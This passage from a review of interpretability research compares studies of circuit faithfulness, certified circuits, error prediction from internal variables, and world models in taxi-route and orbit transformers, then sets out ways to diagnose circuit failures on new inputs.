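Testing on a broader set of prompts doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the scores of circuits found for each task alone (0.92 and 0.60). Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might have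 concluded that one mechanism does both tasks. Rai and colleagues recommend grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms.

### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which the model should output D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

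The circuits looked specialised because they contained different connections and were larger for rare tokens, but connections found in only one band also helped in the others. A core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Interchange interventions showed that internal states from one band could replace those from another. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits that did the same thing.

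A test that finds no difference may just be insensitive. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore checked their method on small transformers trained to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of the transformers used different groups of components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference. On the copying task itself, the method could reliably detect an advantage for a band's own circuit only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could not detect specialisation within a component or at particular word positions.

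When cutting connections, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This also raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The two studies are compatible. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves a copying problem mostly unchanged, whereas asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require the model to find information in another way. Together, the studies suggest that researchers should not infer different mechanisms from different-looking circuits. In the study by Rai and colleagues, circuits overlapped almost as much in pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) as in pairs that transferred one way (0.55). A failed transfer is better evidence of different mechanisms, but a transfer can also fail because the search dropped a connection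 that matters only on the other version of the task. Swapping internal states between the two versions, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did between frequency bands, would test more directly whether the versions share a step.

### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that a circuit doesn't depend on a few of the examples used to find it. They repeat the search many times, deleting a random selection of examples each time. If a component appears in more than a fraction τ of the searches, it belongs to the circuit. If it is absent from more than a fraction τ, it does not. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves it out. With probability p of deleting each example, these decisions stay the same after up to r edits to the set of examples, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

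r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down

For example, with τ = 0.95 and p = 0.89, r is 5. Each search then uses only about one example in nine.

The guarantee covers which components the method selects, with a stated level of statistical confidence, but not how well they work on new inputs. If nearly every photograph of a crocodile also shows muddy water, a component that detects muddy water could be selected in every search and certified.

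Anani and colleagues used ordinary photographs to find circuits in image classifiers, then tested the circuits on four sets of altered or unusual images. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than the uncertified ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons, though the typical gain was smaller. Anani and colleagues argue that a circuit can't be expected to work on shifted data if it changes whenever someone edits the examples used to find it. The copying circuits are a counterexample, because they changed from one search to the next and still worked across all the frequency bands.

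### Using internal variables to predict errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing how a model solves a task helps to predict when it will get a new version of the task wrong. In one task, Llama 3 8B has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers yes if both are true. Changing how the prompt writes the currency makes no difference to this algorithm, but it reduced the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

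Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Use distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts to find the directions in the activations that carry each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record its value for one variable.
3. Insert that value into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Check whether the answers are the ones the algorithm gives after the same swap. The more often they are, the more likely it is that the model has answered the new prompt correctly.

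They compared this with the model's confidence in its own answer and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last prompt token. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
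|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

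Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested. The probe's results on the price task show why a variable's causal role matters. On ordinary prompts the probe scored 0.955, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but its score fell to 0.627 with the new currency format. The probe had presumably relied on something that correlated with correct answers on the ordinary prompts but had little to do with how the model reached them.

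Alignments with higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally predicted errors better, but some directions in early layers had accuracy close to 100% and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. They suggest preferring the alignment that predicts errors better when two have similar interchange-intervention accuracy. This would help researchers choose between some of the many alignments that fit a network equally well.

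The method has to run the model on each new prompt and inspect its internals, so it detects whether a known mechanism is working in that case but can't predict this in advance. It also depends on how much researchers know about the mechanism. On ordinary exam questions, which share little except their multiple-choice format, it did slightly worse than the model's own confidence.

### Taxi routes

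Other researchers test a model's outputs, rather than its circuits, to see whether it has learned the structure of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were valid. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' routes implied, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models also did much worse when forced to take detours.

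Valid next steps are weak evidence that a model tracks the underlying situation, because many situations allow the same steps. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it has no information about the board. A better test uses longer sequences. If two routes end at the same intersection, for instance, the same continuations are possible after both. A model that represents the streets accurately should therefore treat the two routes alike, but the taxi models often didn't.

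These tests examine behaviour rather than circuits, so they can't distinguish a model with a bad map from one that has a good map but loses track of its position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model that had learned from random walks and found evidence of a good map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. When they used the states of random intersections instead, the model chose that turn in 8% of trials.

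They traced the errors to a weak position signal. Rides in training began 9 moves from the destination, but the routes used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 moves away. When the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, which almost never happened in training, the signal for its current intersection became much weaker. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so another intersection's signal could then be stronger and favour a turn that didn't exist at the taxi's real position.

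Strengthening the correct signal after every move reduced the errors. The share of long rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of successful detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, though more than a quarter still failed. This supports the diagnosis but doesn't show that the model used its map of the streets, because the signal for an intersection also carries information about which turns are legal there.

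Vafa and colleagues' negative conclusion looks more accurate for the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections from these models, which completed 0% and 0.2% of detours. Poor performance on detours therefore had different causes in different models, and the behavioural tests could not have distinguished these causes.

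### Orbits without a law of force

Geiger and colleagues also want an explanation to predict what a network will do after further training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network in this way in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict where planets would go, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples whose correct output was the gravitational force on the planet. In Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

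The model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit its predictions, they found laws that made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. They describe the model as behaving as if it had learned separate rules of thumb.

In Othello and some simpler problems, they randomly labelled each possible state 0 or 1, trained a model on a few labelled examples, and looked at how it extended the labels to other inputs. A model that organises its inputs by the state of the board should give the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. The models instead tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. They may still represent the board, however. Beckmann and colleagues found that in the taxi model, intersections with the same legal turns have similar but distinguishable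 activations.

Vafa and colleagues chose a behavioural test because large models are hard to analyse internally, and because what researchers find inside may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. This choice limits what the orbit result shows about computation. The test involves further training, which changes the network's weights and teaches it to output forces instead of orbits. The network's failure shows that learning to predict orbits didn't make forces easy to learn, but it doesn't show how the network predicted the orbits. Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with a force, and a network could likewise follow a sound procedure for orbits without calculating force. The result counts against the claim that the network computes Newtonian force, but not against every claim that it follows a general procedure for orbits.

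### Telling three failures apart

When a network gives wrong answers on new inputs, a claim about one of its circuits may have failed in any of these ways:

- **Unused:** The circuit has no effect on the answer, which comes from other parts of the network.
- **Malfunctioning:** The circuit produces the answer, but one of its steps goes wrong.
- **Misapplied:** Every step goes right, but the task now calls for a different relation.

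Researchers can use interchange interventions to distinguish these cases if they already have an algorithm and an alignment that worked on familiar inputs. They read the circuit's intermediate values on the new prompt and compare them with the algorithm's. They also insert values from familiar prompts into the circuit's run on the new prompt.

| Failure | Intermediate values on the new prompt | Effect of inserting values from familiar prompts |
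|---|---|---|
| Unused | may be right or wrong | the answer doesn't change as the algorithm predicts |
| Malfunctioning | wrong from some step onwards | the answer becomes right if the inserted value comes after the fault |
| Misapplied | all match the algorithm | the answer changes as the algorithm predicts, but is still wrong for the task |

A swap can activate a dormant route, so an unused circuit may appear to be in use. Researchers should also ablate the circuit on the new prompt and check whether the answer changes, though backup components can hide the effect.

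The taxi model trained on random walks was malfunctioning, since strengthening one signal corrected many of its mistakes. GPT-2's circuit was misapplied to years BC, because it made larger numbers more likely, as usual. Counterfactual simulation alone can't distinguish an unused circuit from a malfunctioning one, since it only moves values from new prompts into familiar ones. Researchers would also need to move values from familiar prompts into new ones.

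A model can give right answers on new inputs without relying on the same circuit. For example, it can answer questions about both the first and the eighth object in a list using different connections for each. To extend a claim about a circuit to new inputs, researchers therefore have to test the circuit on those inputs as well as checking the model's answers.

Researchers who make a claim about a circuit should specify the model, the form of the prompts, the range of values tested and how they cut the other connections. For example, "Llama computes entity binding with this circuit" is too broad if they found the circuit using only questions about the first object. They can still extend the claim beyond what they tested, as long as they label the extension as a prediction.

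Facts about the world belong in a separate sentence from the claim about the circuit, because they can change while the network stays the same. For the greater-than circuit, a researcher could write: "On the war, price and BC prompts tested, this circuit in GPT-2 small raises the probability of two-digit endings greater than the one in the prompt. For years AD within one century, those endings indicate later years."
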